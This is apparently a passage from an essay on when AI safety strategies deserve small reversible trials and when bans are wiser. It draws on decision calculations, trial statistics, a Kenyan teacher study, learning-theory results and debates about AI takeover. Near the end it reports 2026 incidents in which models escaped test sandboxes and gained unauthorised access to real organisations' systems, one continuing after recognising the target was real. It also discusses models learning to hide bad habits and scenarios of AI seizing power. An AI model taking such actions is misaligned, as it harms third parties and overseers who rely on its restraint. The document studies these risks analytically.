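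The same thing can happen with the strategy in the earlier calculations, which had a 30% chance of being worth +10 and a 70% chance of being worth −10. Suppose an organisation can repeat its trial as often as it likes, each trial reduces the payoff by 0.5 and gives the right reading 80% of the time, and errors in different trials are independent. Under the best policy, the organisation runs one trial and gives up permanently if the reading is bad. If the reading is good, it runs another trial and adopts the strategy if that reading is also good. If the second reading is bad, the two readings cancel out and the organisation starts again. This policy permanently rejects a helpful strategy about 24% of the time and adopts a harmful one about 5% of the time. More trials would reduce these errors, but the benefit would be smaller than the reduction in payoff from running them.

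An organisation that starts with a credence below about 14% in the strategy should not run even one trial, so it will never learn about the strategy from its own experience. That is reasonable if its credences are accurate. If it gives 10% to many strategies and one in ten of them would help, it wrongly rejects about as many as it expected to. But people usually check such figures by comparing predictions with outcomes, and untried strategies have no outcomes. A group that always says 10% when 40% of the strategies would help could therefore go on making that error indefinitely.

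Rothschild's result therefore shows that a ban can be rational but mistaken. Whether a particular ban is rational depends on what its supporters believe and how much a trial would cost, and that cost can change. If it fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the organisation that gave up after one bad reading should run another trial. People who reject a strategy because it is too expensive to test should therefore recheck the cost from time to time.

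### Evidence without a trial

In the bean and bee experiments, some participants could learn only by trying. In real life, people who oppose a strategy can get evidence about it from theory, simulation, similar interventions and people who ignore the ban. This is a serious objection to the idea that bans prevent learning, but the evidence has to bear on whether the strategy does more good than harm, and each source can mislead.

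Theory can show whether a strategy helps or harms overall if every important effect points the same way, or if the theory is good enough to identify the largest effect. More often, it describes only one effect well. For example, Wei Dai argues that solving obvious safety problems leads to earlier releases, which is a reason to expect one kind of harm. The net effect also depends on how much danger the solved problems would have caused and how much earlier the release comes, and reasoning about incentives alone doesn't provide those numbers. If people ban a strategy because of a theory and then use the same theory to review the ban, they will probably repeat any mistake in the theory.

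Simulations make assumptions explicit and let researchers change them one at a time. They can show whether something helps or harms if they include the process that determines this, but leaving something out can reverse the answer. In the bee simulation, learning to focus on a few features improved the results when the learner saw every outcome, and made them worse when it saw only the outcomes of its own choices. A modeller who assumed the wrong kind of feedback would have mistaken harm for benefit, or the reverse. Rich and Gureckis also used the simulation to design changes that might help people avoid the trap, but their later experiments show how hard it can be to avoid, even when researchers expect an intervention to work.

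Evidence from similar interventions is useful when they share the feature that would make the banned strategy helpful or harmful, not just a name or a purpose. For example, a general fall in funding and a halt to unsafe systems both slow AI development, but the fall in funding could also reduce safety research. Harm caused in that way would be weak evidence against the halt. The bee experiment shows how easily people choose the wrong feature, and the bean experiment suggests they will give too much weight to a resemblance to something bad.

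People who ignore the ban provide the most direct evidence, but they may not be typical. For example, a strategy might be worth +1 when careful people use it and −3 when reckless people do. If 80% of those who ignore the ban are reckless, the average result is −2.2 and the ban looks wise. If careful people would make up 80% of users once the ban ended, the average would be +0.2. The bias can also make the strategy look better than it is, if only the most skilled people dare to break the rule or if rule-breakers hide their failures. Comparing results among people who took similar care helps. Accidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, where graders scored a model's reasoning by mistake, avoid some of this bias because nobody chose to break the rule.

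Pooling everyone's experience does not always correct a mistaken belief. Denrell gives the example of online reviews: shoppers avoid products with bad ratings, so few people buy them and write the reviews that might show a rating was unfair. A field that shares a low opinion of a strategy could have the same problem. *Hot Stove Effect* points out that friends and bosses can also break this pattern by getting us to do things we would otherwise avoid. Someone assigned to a project they distrust may find out they were wrong about it.

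Watching someone else succeed is an unreliable way to correct a mistaken belief. In *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2025) ran five experiments in which people who had fallen into a learning trap watched a partner use the best rule. A significant number escaped, but most remained trapped. The partner's choices were evidence that a better rule existed, but the observers still had to work out what it was. A group that sees a competitor use a banned strategy without apparent harm has a similar difficulty, since it may not know which precautions mattered.

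## When a small, reversible trial can show the sign

Theory, simulation and other people's experience often don't settle the sign of a strategy's effect, and a small trial may then be the best way to find out. This works only under four conditions. People must be able to undo the trial. The effect must appear soon enough, and in enough cases, to be measured. It must have the same sign in wide use as in the trial. And someone must have decided in advance what to do after each result.

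### Undoing the trial

A trial is *reversible* if people can undo its effects without too much expense or harm, including its effects on institutions and on what others know. Changing a setting back is usually easier than undoing its effects. If a developer tries a new reward in a training run and dislikes the result, it can quickly restore the old reward. But the model has already learned from the new one, so the developer also has to discard that model and return to an earlier copy. If the developer has already released the model, it has to withdraw a product that people are using.

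Published knowledge is much harder to take back. A team that tests a dangerous technique and publishes the method cannot make readers forget it. The team can decide before the trial who will see the details, but secrecy also keeps out critics who might find a mistake.

A political precedent can outlast the policy that set it. By the time a government repeals a law after a trial period, the law's opponents have already organised, and both sides will cite the trial whenever anyone proposes something similar. So a badly run trial can discredit a whole class of strategies, even if only the execution was at fault.

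A funded programme also creates jobs, and the people who hold them will defend it. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) describes how the Kenyan government hired 18,000 teachers in October 2010 on two-year contracts that were not renewable, so the scheme was due to end by itself. The teachers' union sued and then led a national strike, and within a year the government had made all 18,000 permanent.

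Entrenchment of this kind lowers the value of a trial just as a team's attachment to its own technique does. The earlier calculation depends on how often people keep a strategy after a bad result, not on whether they keep it because they are fond of it or because they cannot get rid of it.

The means of undoing a trial can also fail. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, recalls the Viking 1 lander, which NASA's engineers had designed to accept software updates from Earth while on Mars. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the lander's antenna-pointing software, so it could receive no further updates and NASA lost it for good. A trial that might damage a developer's ability to monitor or retrain a model has the same weakness, so the developer should not count it as reversible just because retraining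 is normally possible.

In biology, reversibility can depend on how a company releases its model. In 2025 the research group Active Site had 153 novices spend eight weeks on basic laboratory tasks, such as those involved in reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. One randomly chosen group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. In a February 2026 post for METR, which evaluates AI models, one of the researchers argues that such trials are too slow to run before every release. He proposes that companies rely on quicker tests for each model, with larger trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quick tests can be trusted.

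The proposal works only if a company can act on a trial that finishes after the release. With a closed-weight model, the company keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on its own servers, so it can tighten the safeguards for everyone. According to the post, the approach fails for releases the company cannot roll back. Publishing the weights is the clearest example, because people may already have copied them and can remove the safeguards from their copies. Even with closed weights, a company cannot undo misuse that has already happened. The post argues for accepting a few months of higher risk only where misuse is unlikely, and not where the stakes are too high or the wait for the next trial is too long.

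### Seeing the effect in time

Suppose a model gives a deceptive answer to 20% of a set of test questions, and a new training method might lower that rate. A team compares two groups of cases, called *arms*, one with the new method and one without. The usual standard is a 5% two-sided test with 80% power. If the method makes no difference, 5% of such trials will wrongly appear to show an effect in one direction or the other. If it makes a difference of the size the team is looking for, 80% of them will detect it. Writing p₁ and p₂ for the two rates, the number of cases needed in each arm is about

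n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The team needs about 900 cases per arm to detect a fall from 20% to 15%, and about 24,600 to detect a fall from 20% to 19%. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so an effect one fifth as large takes roughly 25 times as many cases (slightly more here, because the rates have also changed).

A trial that only has to get the direction right can be much smaller. With 100 cases per arm, a method that lowers the rate from 20% to 15% will have the lower observed rate about 80% of the time, and one that raises it to 25% will have the lower observed rate less than 20% of the time. That is about as reliable as the trial in the earlier example, which was worth running when the possible gain and loss were equal. If the effect is only one percentage point, a trial needs about 2,300 cases per arm to be as reliable.

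When the possible loss is ten times the gain, the limit on false positives was 3.4%, and 100 cases are far too few. The standard test meets that limit, because a method with no effect will produce a significant improvement at most 2.5% of the time, and a harmful one will do so even less often. But these rates only cover errors from chance. If deceptive answers on a test are a poor guide to the harm people care about, a larger sample will only measure those answers more precisely.

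Failing to find an effect is also weak evidence when a trial is small. The biology trial found no significant effect of AI on whether novices completed all three core tasks. If its 153 participants had been split evenly and 20% of the internet group had succeeded, a trial of that size would usually have detected a rise to 40%. It would have missed a rise to 30% about 70% of the time. (These success rates are illustrative.)

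All these figures depend on the cases being independent. In the Kenyan study, Bold and colleagues tested 8,812 pupils, but pupils at the same school tend to have similar scores. There were about 47 pupils per school, and the correlation between schoolmates was 0.33. The standard correction divides the sample by 1 + 46 × 0.33, or about 16, which leaves the equivalent of roughly 550 independent pupils. AI experiments have the same problem. A team can learn a lot about one trained model from a thousand of its answers, but if the question is what a training method usually does, the team may have only one case.

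Rare harms need a different calculation, because a trial may not produce any. If each case has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, the upper 95% bound on the harm rate after n cases without harm. Thirty such cases therefore rule out a harm rate above about 10%, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. If one of the 3,000 cases is harmful, the bound rises to about 1 in 630. Showing that a strategy has made a rare harm more common takes even more cases. Detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, at the usual standard, takes about 23,500 per arm.

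More cases do not help if the harm takes longer to appear than people can wait. The biology trial needed four people's full attention for more than a year, and AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. At $1.9 million, it cost less than one of the leading sets of biology test questions, so the post identifies skilled staff as the main constraint. The post also suggests that a standing team could run later trials faster, and that adding another model to an existing trial would be easy. These changes would shorten the preparation, but an effect that takes five years to develop would still not appear in eight weeks.

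### Whether the sign survives growth in scale

Contract teachers in Kenya earn less than civil servants and work for fixed terms. In theory they teach better because they can lose their jobs, and several earlier trials had found that they raised test scores. Bold and colleagues tested whether they would still do so if a government ran the scheme. They randomly assigned 64 state primary schools to get a contract teacher through the charity World Vision Kenya, 64 to get one through the Ministry of Education on an identical contract, and 64 to get none.

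After 17 months, scores in the charity's schools were 0.18 standard deviations higher than in schools without a contract teacher. In the ministry's schools the gain was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Both figures adjust for scores before the trial, when the ministry's schools happened to be ahead. Without that adjustment the gains are 0.15 and 0.12, and the gap between them could easily be chance. Bold and colleagues checked for tampering and faulty tests, found no cause for concern, and prefer the adjusted figures. That seems reasonable, but because the gap depends on the adjustment, the evidence for it is less solid than it looks from the adjusted figures alone.

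The ministry paid its teachers about three months late on average, compared with two months for the charity, and its schools received fewer monitoring visits. Politics probably mattered too. The ministry was hiring 18,000 teachers nationwide during the trial, and the union was fighting the plan. About 38% of the ministry's teachers in the trial thought the union represented their interests, compared with 15% of the charity's. The threat of losing a contract would not have motivated teachers who expected to get permanent jobs regardless. In the ministry's schools, pupils gained less where the teacher had met union representatives or worked alongside one of the 18,000, and the charity's schools showed no such pattern. Bold and colleagues tentatively attribute about half the gap to this backlash, because teachers' contact with the union was not random.

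The ministry's teachers did no measurable harm to learning, but a programme that costs money without improving learning has a negative net effect. The sign of a policy's net effect can therefore change even if its measured benefit only falls to zero. The trial compared two organisations that each managed 64 schools while a national scheme was under way. It did not measure the national scheme itself, which could have gone better or worse.

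The sign of an effect can also change past a threshold. A little pressure on a model's behaviour might remove a bad habit, while more pressure might teach the model to hide it. If the change happens at ten times the pressure used in the trial, the trial will show only the benefit. Testing several increasing amounts helps, because the benefit may level off before it reverses. But it may also reverse without levelling off first, and the trials give little evidence about amounts beyond the largest one tested.

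Rivals may also ignore a small trial and respond to a large one. Suppose delaying releases for extra safety checks is worth +4 to the world if competitors carry on as before, and −6 if they rush to take the lead. A minor company that delays one product will provoke nobody, so its trial will measure +4 even if a market leader that did the same would cause a race. A trial can also make delay look worse than it is. A company that delays alone may lose customers and conclude that delay is ruinous, when it would have lost none if all its competitors had delayed too. A larger trial would fix this only if it included the rivals, or at least some with a real reason to react.

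### Trials on AI systems too weak to take over

The most serious doubt about scale concerns AI systems that could overpower humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raise it in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the book's online supplement *A Closer Look at Before and After* gives more detail. "Before" is the period when no AI could kill everyone, and "After" is when one or more could. Researchers can survive failed experiments only Before, but their methods have to work After. The two periods differ in what an AI can gain by betraying people, so good behaviour Before may be a poor guide to behaviour After. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to testing a would-be dictator by giving him pretend power over a town, when he knows that the townspeople are watching and can still remove him.

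Researchers could trick a weak AI into believing that it could take over, and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than the one people need to worry about, and that fake options differ from real ones. Researchers might instead read an AI's internal states and predict what it would do with real power, but the prediction would rely on a theory of how minds change as they become more capable. Nobody could safely test that theory in the conditions that matter.

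Some critics think this exaggerates the break between the two periods. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* finds no sign, in experience with AI so far, of a single threshold beyond which everything is lost. If progress is gradual, researchers might get many attempts on systems that are each only slightly more powerful than the last. A reply in the same discussion is that even gradual progress eventually moves from failures people can learn from to failures that kill them, and that methods must still carry over from the first stage to the second. *Contra Collier on IABIED* suggests that the real disagreement is about whether gradual progress provides more than one chance. A Lawfare review of the book calls its central thesis unproven and lists what happens before the first superhuman system among three questions it leaves open.

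In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates several claims that people often confuse. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a "first critical try", since poison would leave no chance to learn from the mistake. Nobody worries, because poison is so unlikely. So the fact that people cannot learn from a fatal failure doesn't show that the failure is likely. People have also succeeded at hard things the first time, such as landing on the moon, by practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. Carlsmith thinks the real concern, which needs its own evidence, is that AI may not allow enough of this practice, perhaps because AI systems will actively work against attempts to learn their motives.

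Carlsmith also asks whether a first critical try has to happen. For a single AI system, it comes when that system could take over alone if it chose to. He thinks people should try to prevent any one system from reaching that position by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist it. That may mean relying on other AI systems for defence, and those could be dangerous if they cooperated with each other. Even without cooperating, many systems could each seize some power at about the same time and leave humans with none, which he considers harder to prevent. If the seizures were many months apart, people would have more time to notice and correct each one.

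Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can learn something from weaker systems, but *Irretrievability* argues that they will not learn enough. NASA had sound physics, ground tests and experience with earlier probes, and still lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that propellant vapour leaked into the fuel lines over 11 months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those conditions. Engineers understood that probe far better than anyone understands current AI models. His earlier *AGI Ruin* (2022) does not claim that the problem is impossible in principle, given a century and unlimited retries.

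Commenters on *Irretrievability* quote more hopeful researchers. Paul Christiano expects people to learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error, and Sam Marks notes that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are any good at it. One commenter concludes that the two sides disagree about how much carries over from weak systems to strong ones, and that the essay's arguments cannot settle this.

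We can put that amount into the earlier calculation, where the trial was worth 1 with equal stakes. Let t be the probability that a trial on weak systems reflects what would happen with systems that could take over. Suppose that otherwise the trial always gives a good reading, because the AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win. The value of the trial is then 5t − 4, so it is worth running only if t is above 80%. If the bad outcome is −100, t must be above about 96%, even for a trial that makes no errors of its own. Someone who thinks the bad outcome is human extinction would require an even higher t.

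Nobody has measured t, and it probably varies between strategies. The argument matters most for methods meant to make a superhuman AI safe. It matters much less for questions like whether a reporting rule makes companies disclose more accidents, because the answer depends on how people behave now. Even in the example, a bad reading is as informative as before, because it can occur only when the trial reflects the truth. Trials on weak systems may therefore be much better at ruling out harmful methods than at showing that a method is safe.

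### Deciding in advance what the result will change

The teachers in the Kenyan government's own trial started work in June 2010, and the ministry began hiring nationally that October, a year before Bold and colleagues tested the pupils. The trial also varied teachers' pay, who hired them, and whether parents' committees were trained to oversee them. In the ministry's schools, the best scores came from combining high pay, hiring by officials and trained committees. The national scheme left out the training, and the closest match to it in the trial had the worst scores. Each combination covered only four schools, so the comparison is shaky, but the trial was meant to provide this kind of evidence, and it came too late to inform the design of the national scheme.

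Before the trial, people need to agree on what they will measure, how many cases they will collect, and what they will do after a good, bad or unclear result. Unclear results need the most attention because supporters will say the trial found no harm and opponents will say it found no benefit. A simple rule would be to extend the trial once, to a size chosen in advance, and keep the ban if the result is still unclear.

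The trial's size has to be fixed in advance because people who keep checking their results can stop when chance has produced an apparent effect. If a team looks at its data at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of finding an effect where none exists rises from 5% to about 14%. Half of those errors will favour the strategy, so the chance of wrongly favouring it is about 7%, about twice the 3.4% allowed in the example with the large loss. Teams can look early if they require stronger evidence each time they do.

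The team running the trial also needs a rule for stopping when something goes wrong. If it stops after any disappointing result, it will reproduce the hot stove effect, because unlucky trials will end early and nobody will correct their results. It makes sense to stop immediately for harms above a stated severity, and otherwise to continue to the planned sample size. Someone without a stake in the strategy should have the authority to stop the trial. The trial also needs an end date, after which its funding stops unless someone decides to renew it.

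The METR post recommends registering predictions beforehand, as the biology team did, and working out which results should trigger stronger safeguards. It also recommends that companies build those safeguards before they are needed, because filters that block dangerous biology questions probably took months to develop. A company that has promised to act on a bad result but has no safeguards ready will be under pressure to explain the result away.

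### Trials that meet only some of the conditions

The biology trial could not show whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons, which is a different and perhaps more serious danger. It may also have underestimated what AI can do for novices, since 40% of the participants never uploaded an image to get help. But it showed how well novices manage without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. If a later trial finds that AI raises success by 15 percentage points, people will have a better idea of how much that matters.

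It also tested the experts' predictions. The result surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. When nobody has tried a strategy, a safe trial of a related question can at least show whose predictions deserve more trust, even if it doesn't show whether the disputed strategy would help or harm.

A trial may reveal harm early even if it can't settle what would happen at scale. In some experiments with training methods, for example, developers can measure the effect within days and discard the model afterwards, but they have to guess what the method would do to a much stronger system. When a trial can't be reversed, however, useful information doesn't repair the damage it does, and some tests have caused the damage they were meant to measure.

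If a trial meets every condition except the link to a decision, its results may still help someone else. The Kenyan study came too late for Kenya's ministry, but any government considering contract teachers can now find out, before hiring them, how its teachers' union would respond.

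## When trying is too dangerous

A disappointing contract-teacher scheme wastes the Kenyan government's money, but the ministry can try something else afterwards. After some mistakes, there is no chance to try anything else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) describes the simplest form of this difficulty, the *Heaven or Hell problem*. A learner has two actions that it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner has no information about which is which. In a harsher version, the gain from the good action and the loss from the bad one are both unlimited.

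The learner can only guess, because trying an action would reveal the answer only once it was already in Heaven or Hell, and it can't take a smaller step first. Every method with a guarantee therefore adds an assumption. Most assume that the learner can recover from any error, for instance because someone resets it after each attempt. Others assume that it knows in advance which actions are dangerous, or that it can ask for help. Some researchers get their guarantee by comparing the learner only with what was still possible after its earlier mistakes, which means that a learner in Hell counts as performing perfectly because every action there is equally bad.

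### A learner that can abstain

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study a learner that can safely abstain but cannot ask for help. In each of T rounds, it sees a situation described by n numbers and either abstains or commits. Abstaining always gives a payoff of 0. Committing means following a policy the learner already has, and the payoff is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The learner sees the payoff of committing, with some random noise, only when it commits.

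Two assumptions link strange situations to familiar ones. Liaw and Plaut put the familiar case at the origin, where all n numbers are zero, and assume that committing there pays more than 0. The distance from the origin, written ‖x‖, measures how strange a situation x is. They also assume that similar situations have similar payoffs. If r(x) is the payoff from committing in situation x, then for any two situations x and y

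|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖

The number L limits how fast the payoff can fall as situations become stranger. If L is 2, committing at a distance of 5 can lose at most 10.

The learner's *regret* is the gap between what it earned and what it would have earned by choosing correctly in every round. The learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, because its average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

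Many standard methods begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut prove that this can make expected regret infinite. Their proof requires the average distance from the origin, E‖x‖, to be infinite, which can happen if very strange situations are rare but not rare enough. For example, the chance that a situation lies farther away than d might be 1/d for every d above 1. If the payoff falls as fast as the similarity assumption allows, so that r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖, a learner that always commits in the first round has an expected regret of at least

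L × E‖x‖ − 1 = ∞

Waiting for a fixed number of rounds doesn't help, and neither does committing with a fixed probability. The learner has to check how strange the situation is before it acts. But the result depends heavily on the average distance in the example being infinite. If distances were capped at a million, the average would be about 15, and with L at 1 the average loss from the blind first step would be only about 14.

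Liaw and Plaut prove that no method, however cautious, can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T if every situation lies at distance T, so that the learner never sees anything familiar. Their proof uses two worlds that both fit everything the learner knows. Committing always pays 1 in the good world and 1 − LT in the bad one. If the two are equally likely, a learner that never commits misses a gain of T in the good world, so its expected regret is T/2. A learner that commits even once loses LT − 1 in the bad world, so its expected regret is at least (LT − 1)/2. Both amounts grow linearly with T.

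Liaw and Plaut conclude that the learner should always abstain in such a case, but their example doesn't quite support this. Let T be 100, and suppose that a single commit shows clearly which world the learner is in. If L is 2, that commit yields −199 in the bad world and allows a total of 100 in the good one, for an average of −49.5, so abstaining is better. If L is 0.5, the learner loses only 49 in the bad world, the average is 25.5, and the test is worth making. Either choice can sacrifice a lot here, and which is better depends on how the possible loss compares with everything the learner could gain later.

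If the situations come independently from one fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut have a method that works. The learner draws a trusted region around the origin and abstains everywhere outside it. It divides the region into small cells and averages the payoffs it has seen in each. It keeps committing in a cell until

average payoff + margin for noise + margin for cell size < 0

and then abstains in that cell for good. The margin for noise is wide at first and narrows as results accumulate, so one unlucky result is unlikely to close a cell. This gives the learner some protection against the hot stove effect in familiar territory, while it takes no chances elsewhere.

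The trusted region has a radius of ln T, which is 6.9 for a thousand rounds and 13.8 for a million. With L at 1, no single commit in a million rounds can lose much more than 14, and the learner has plenty of time to make that up. Its expected regret grows at most in proportion to

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

The part before the plus sign is the regret from learning inside the region, and the part after it is the regret from opportunities missed outside. Average regret goes to zero, but this can take a very long time. With the 1/d distribution, the learner would still abstain from about 7% of situations in a million-round run because they were too strange. For n = 1 and a million rounds, with the constants set to 1, the first part is about 1.9 million, while a learner that never committed would have a regret of at most one million. The guarantee also gets weaker as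 n grows, as Liaw and Plaut acknowledge.

### A learner that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a bleaker result about agents that test every possibility. An *asymptotically optimal* agent eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position, in any environment that follows computable rules. This standard is lenient, because an agent stuck in a trap can meet it by doing as well as the trap allows.

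Even so, the agent must keep trying every course of action, without end, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring. If it stopped testing one, it would be ignoring the possibility that one more attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. A computable environment could work that way and look exactly like the real one until that attempt. Suppose some course of action has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent each time. The chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)^k. If ε is 1%, that chance is at most about 37% for 100 attempts and less than 1% for 500.

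Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an agent that can act freely in the real world can normally also harm itself. Their theorem assumes that the real environment does not keep offering close to the maximum reward forever.

One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. A sensible agent leaves some questions open, as an example from Cohen and colleagues shows. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. There is a one-half probability that another action never gives a reward. Otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent values each round 10% less than the one before. It should try the uncertain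 action at the start. But if it tries at round 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward has fallen to about 1%, which is too low to justify giving up the certain 0.5 for another test.

If the AI safety field eventually tried every strategy because any of them might turn out to be wonderful, it would be following a mild version of an asymptotically optimal agent's policy. That would be safe only if none of the trials could do irreparable damage.

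### Asking a mentor

A learner can avoid dangerous experiments if someone else already knows what is safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models a learner that can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. Each round's payoff is the chance of getting through it without a catastrophe. The learner tries to maximise the product of these chances, because later successes can't make up for a catastrophe. A high average is not enough, since a learner that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

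Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks a mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor could have avoided one with certainty. But suppose the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn from examples, and an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Then, as the number of rounds grows, the learner's total extra risk compared with the mentor falls to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. Plaut and colleagues later extended this result to learners that must also earn a high reward in a world with irreversible changes.

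Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploring to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from it. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and hardly ever hands over control. The mentor doesn't need to be an expert, but must be someone we can trust not to cause the disaster. Cohen and colleagues add that a mentor may avoid a danger without recognising it, because some dangerous sequences of actions are too complicated and unfamiliar for the mentor ever to attempt.

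### What does not carry over to one-off strategies

All these learners face a long series of choices, but people may get only one chance to use a major AI safety strategy. Regret averaged over many rounds would then mean very little. Liaw and Plaut point out that the learner in their model can make up for any given loss if there are enough rounds. Human extinction would leave no later rounds in which to do so.

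The method also requires knowing L, and for AI strategies nobody knows how fast the payoff can fall as conditions become less familiar. If a technique works on weak systems but fails abruptly on systems that could take over, L is enormous, and even a trial close to familiar conditions could be very harmful. We would also have to decide what "close" means, because two AI systems may have similar test scores but differ in the one respect that matters.

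Abstaining is always safe in the model, but sticking with the default in AI safety may not be. If the default could also end in catastrophe, caution is no reason to prefer it. An untried strategy also has no mentor who has used it before, so experts who offer advice are extrapolating too.

People who keep a ban can still get indirect evidence, which is one advantage they have over the model's learner. Liaw and Plaut also suggest a useful extension, not yet analysed, in which good results in one cell could justify widening the trusted region around it. This would formalise a series of trials, each slightly more ambitious than the last.

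### Whether to wait for information

Economists have studied a similar choice about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers the irreversible development of a wilderness when people would learn more about its worth over time. It shows that the prospect of learning strengthens the case for waiting. Economists call the extra value of waiting *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

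Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain the idea with a two-period model. Suppose clearing the land brings 1 this year. From next year, cleared land is worth +10 with a probability of 60% and −10 with a probability of 40%. Clearing now is worth 1 + 6 − 4 = 3. If nobody learns anything by next year, waiting is worth 2, because the owners will clear the land then anyway, so clearing now looks better. But if research will settle the question by next year, they can wait and clear only in the good case, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The quasi-option value is 6 − 2 = 4, the same as the value of perfect information at those odds in the earlier calculation. If clearing brought more than 4 in the first year, the owners should still clear the land now.

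In the model in *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993), the prospect of better information favours conservation only if some findings could be good news and others bad.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, pointed out that people sometimes learn only by developing it. Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the case for some development, and give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill to find out how much there is.

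The effect depends on the size of the first step. Suppose people can learn the value of cleared land only by clearing a share s of it. Waiting is again worth 2. Clearing the share first and then deciding about the rest is worth s + 6 − 4s, or 6 − 3s. If a tenth of the land is enough, that comes to 5.7, compared with 3 for clearing everything at once. At the less favourable odds of 30/70, clearing the share first is worth 3 − 6s and leaving the land alone is worth 0, so the trial is worthwhile only if it takes less than half the land.

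Fisher and Hanemann think that people can usually learn about the environmental costs of development without going ahead with it. Biologists can look for medicinal plants in a forest that nobody has cleared. Graham-Tomasi adds that people often learn more by conserving something than by using it up. AI safety seems to fit this pattern only partly. Developers can study a training method on small models without using it in a product, but they may not learn how competitors would respond to a costly safety rule until someone adopts one.

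Waiting can also be irreversible. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that irreversibility lowers early investment in a policy if people may be unable to reduce that investment later, and raises it if they may be unable to increase it later. Some AI strategies may be hard to increase later. If a safety method needs years of practice on weak systems, each year of waiting leaves less time for that practice.

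### Evaluations that reached real organisations

AI developers test whether their models can break into computer systems, so they know what safeguards a model needs before release. These cyber evaluations looked low-risk because they used fictional targets in environments that were supposed to be sealed off. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

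Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began to review its own records on 23 July. It found signs that Claude, its model, might have reached the internet during tests, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. In six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. By the time Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed anything.

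Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If the runs had been independent, someone who watched 3,000 of them would have had an 88% chance of seeing nothing wrong. By the earlier bound, seeing nothing wrong in 3,000 runs would rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. In practice, nobody was watching closely enough, and the earliest incidents went undiscovered for about three months, so an absence of reported harm was not good evidence that the tests were safe.

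Anthropic and the outside company that ran the tests had misunderstood each other, and machines that should have been sealed off had internet access. The mistake also weakened another safeguard, the model's own restraint. Each model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, so it mostly treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Each of the three incidents involved a different model. The oldest continued after it recognised that its target was real. Another suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise. The newest stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

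When safeguards share an assumption, multiplying their failure rates gives too low a figure. Suppose the seal fails 1% of the time, and a model that knows it is outside does harm 10% of the time. Multiplying gives 0.1%. But if the model believes that nothing it meets is real, it may do harm almost every time the seal fails, and the true figure is then close to 1%. (These rates are invented.)

A sealed environment would not have prevented every incident. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that one of the same models had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

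Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, announced that internal and external evaluations had resumed. The internal pause was brief, while the external one lasted "several weeks", according to Reuters. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company also paused some training.

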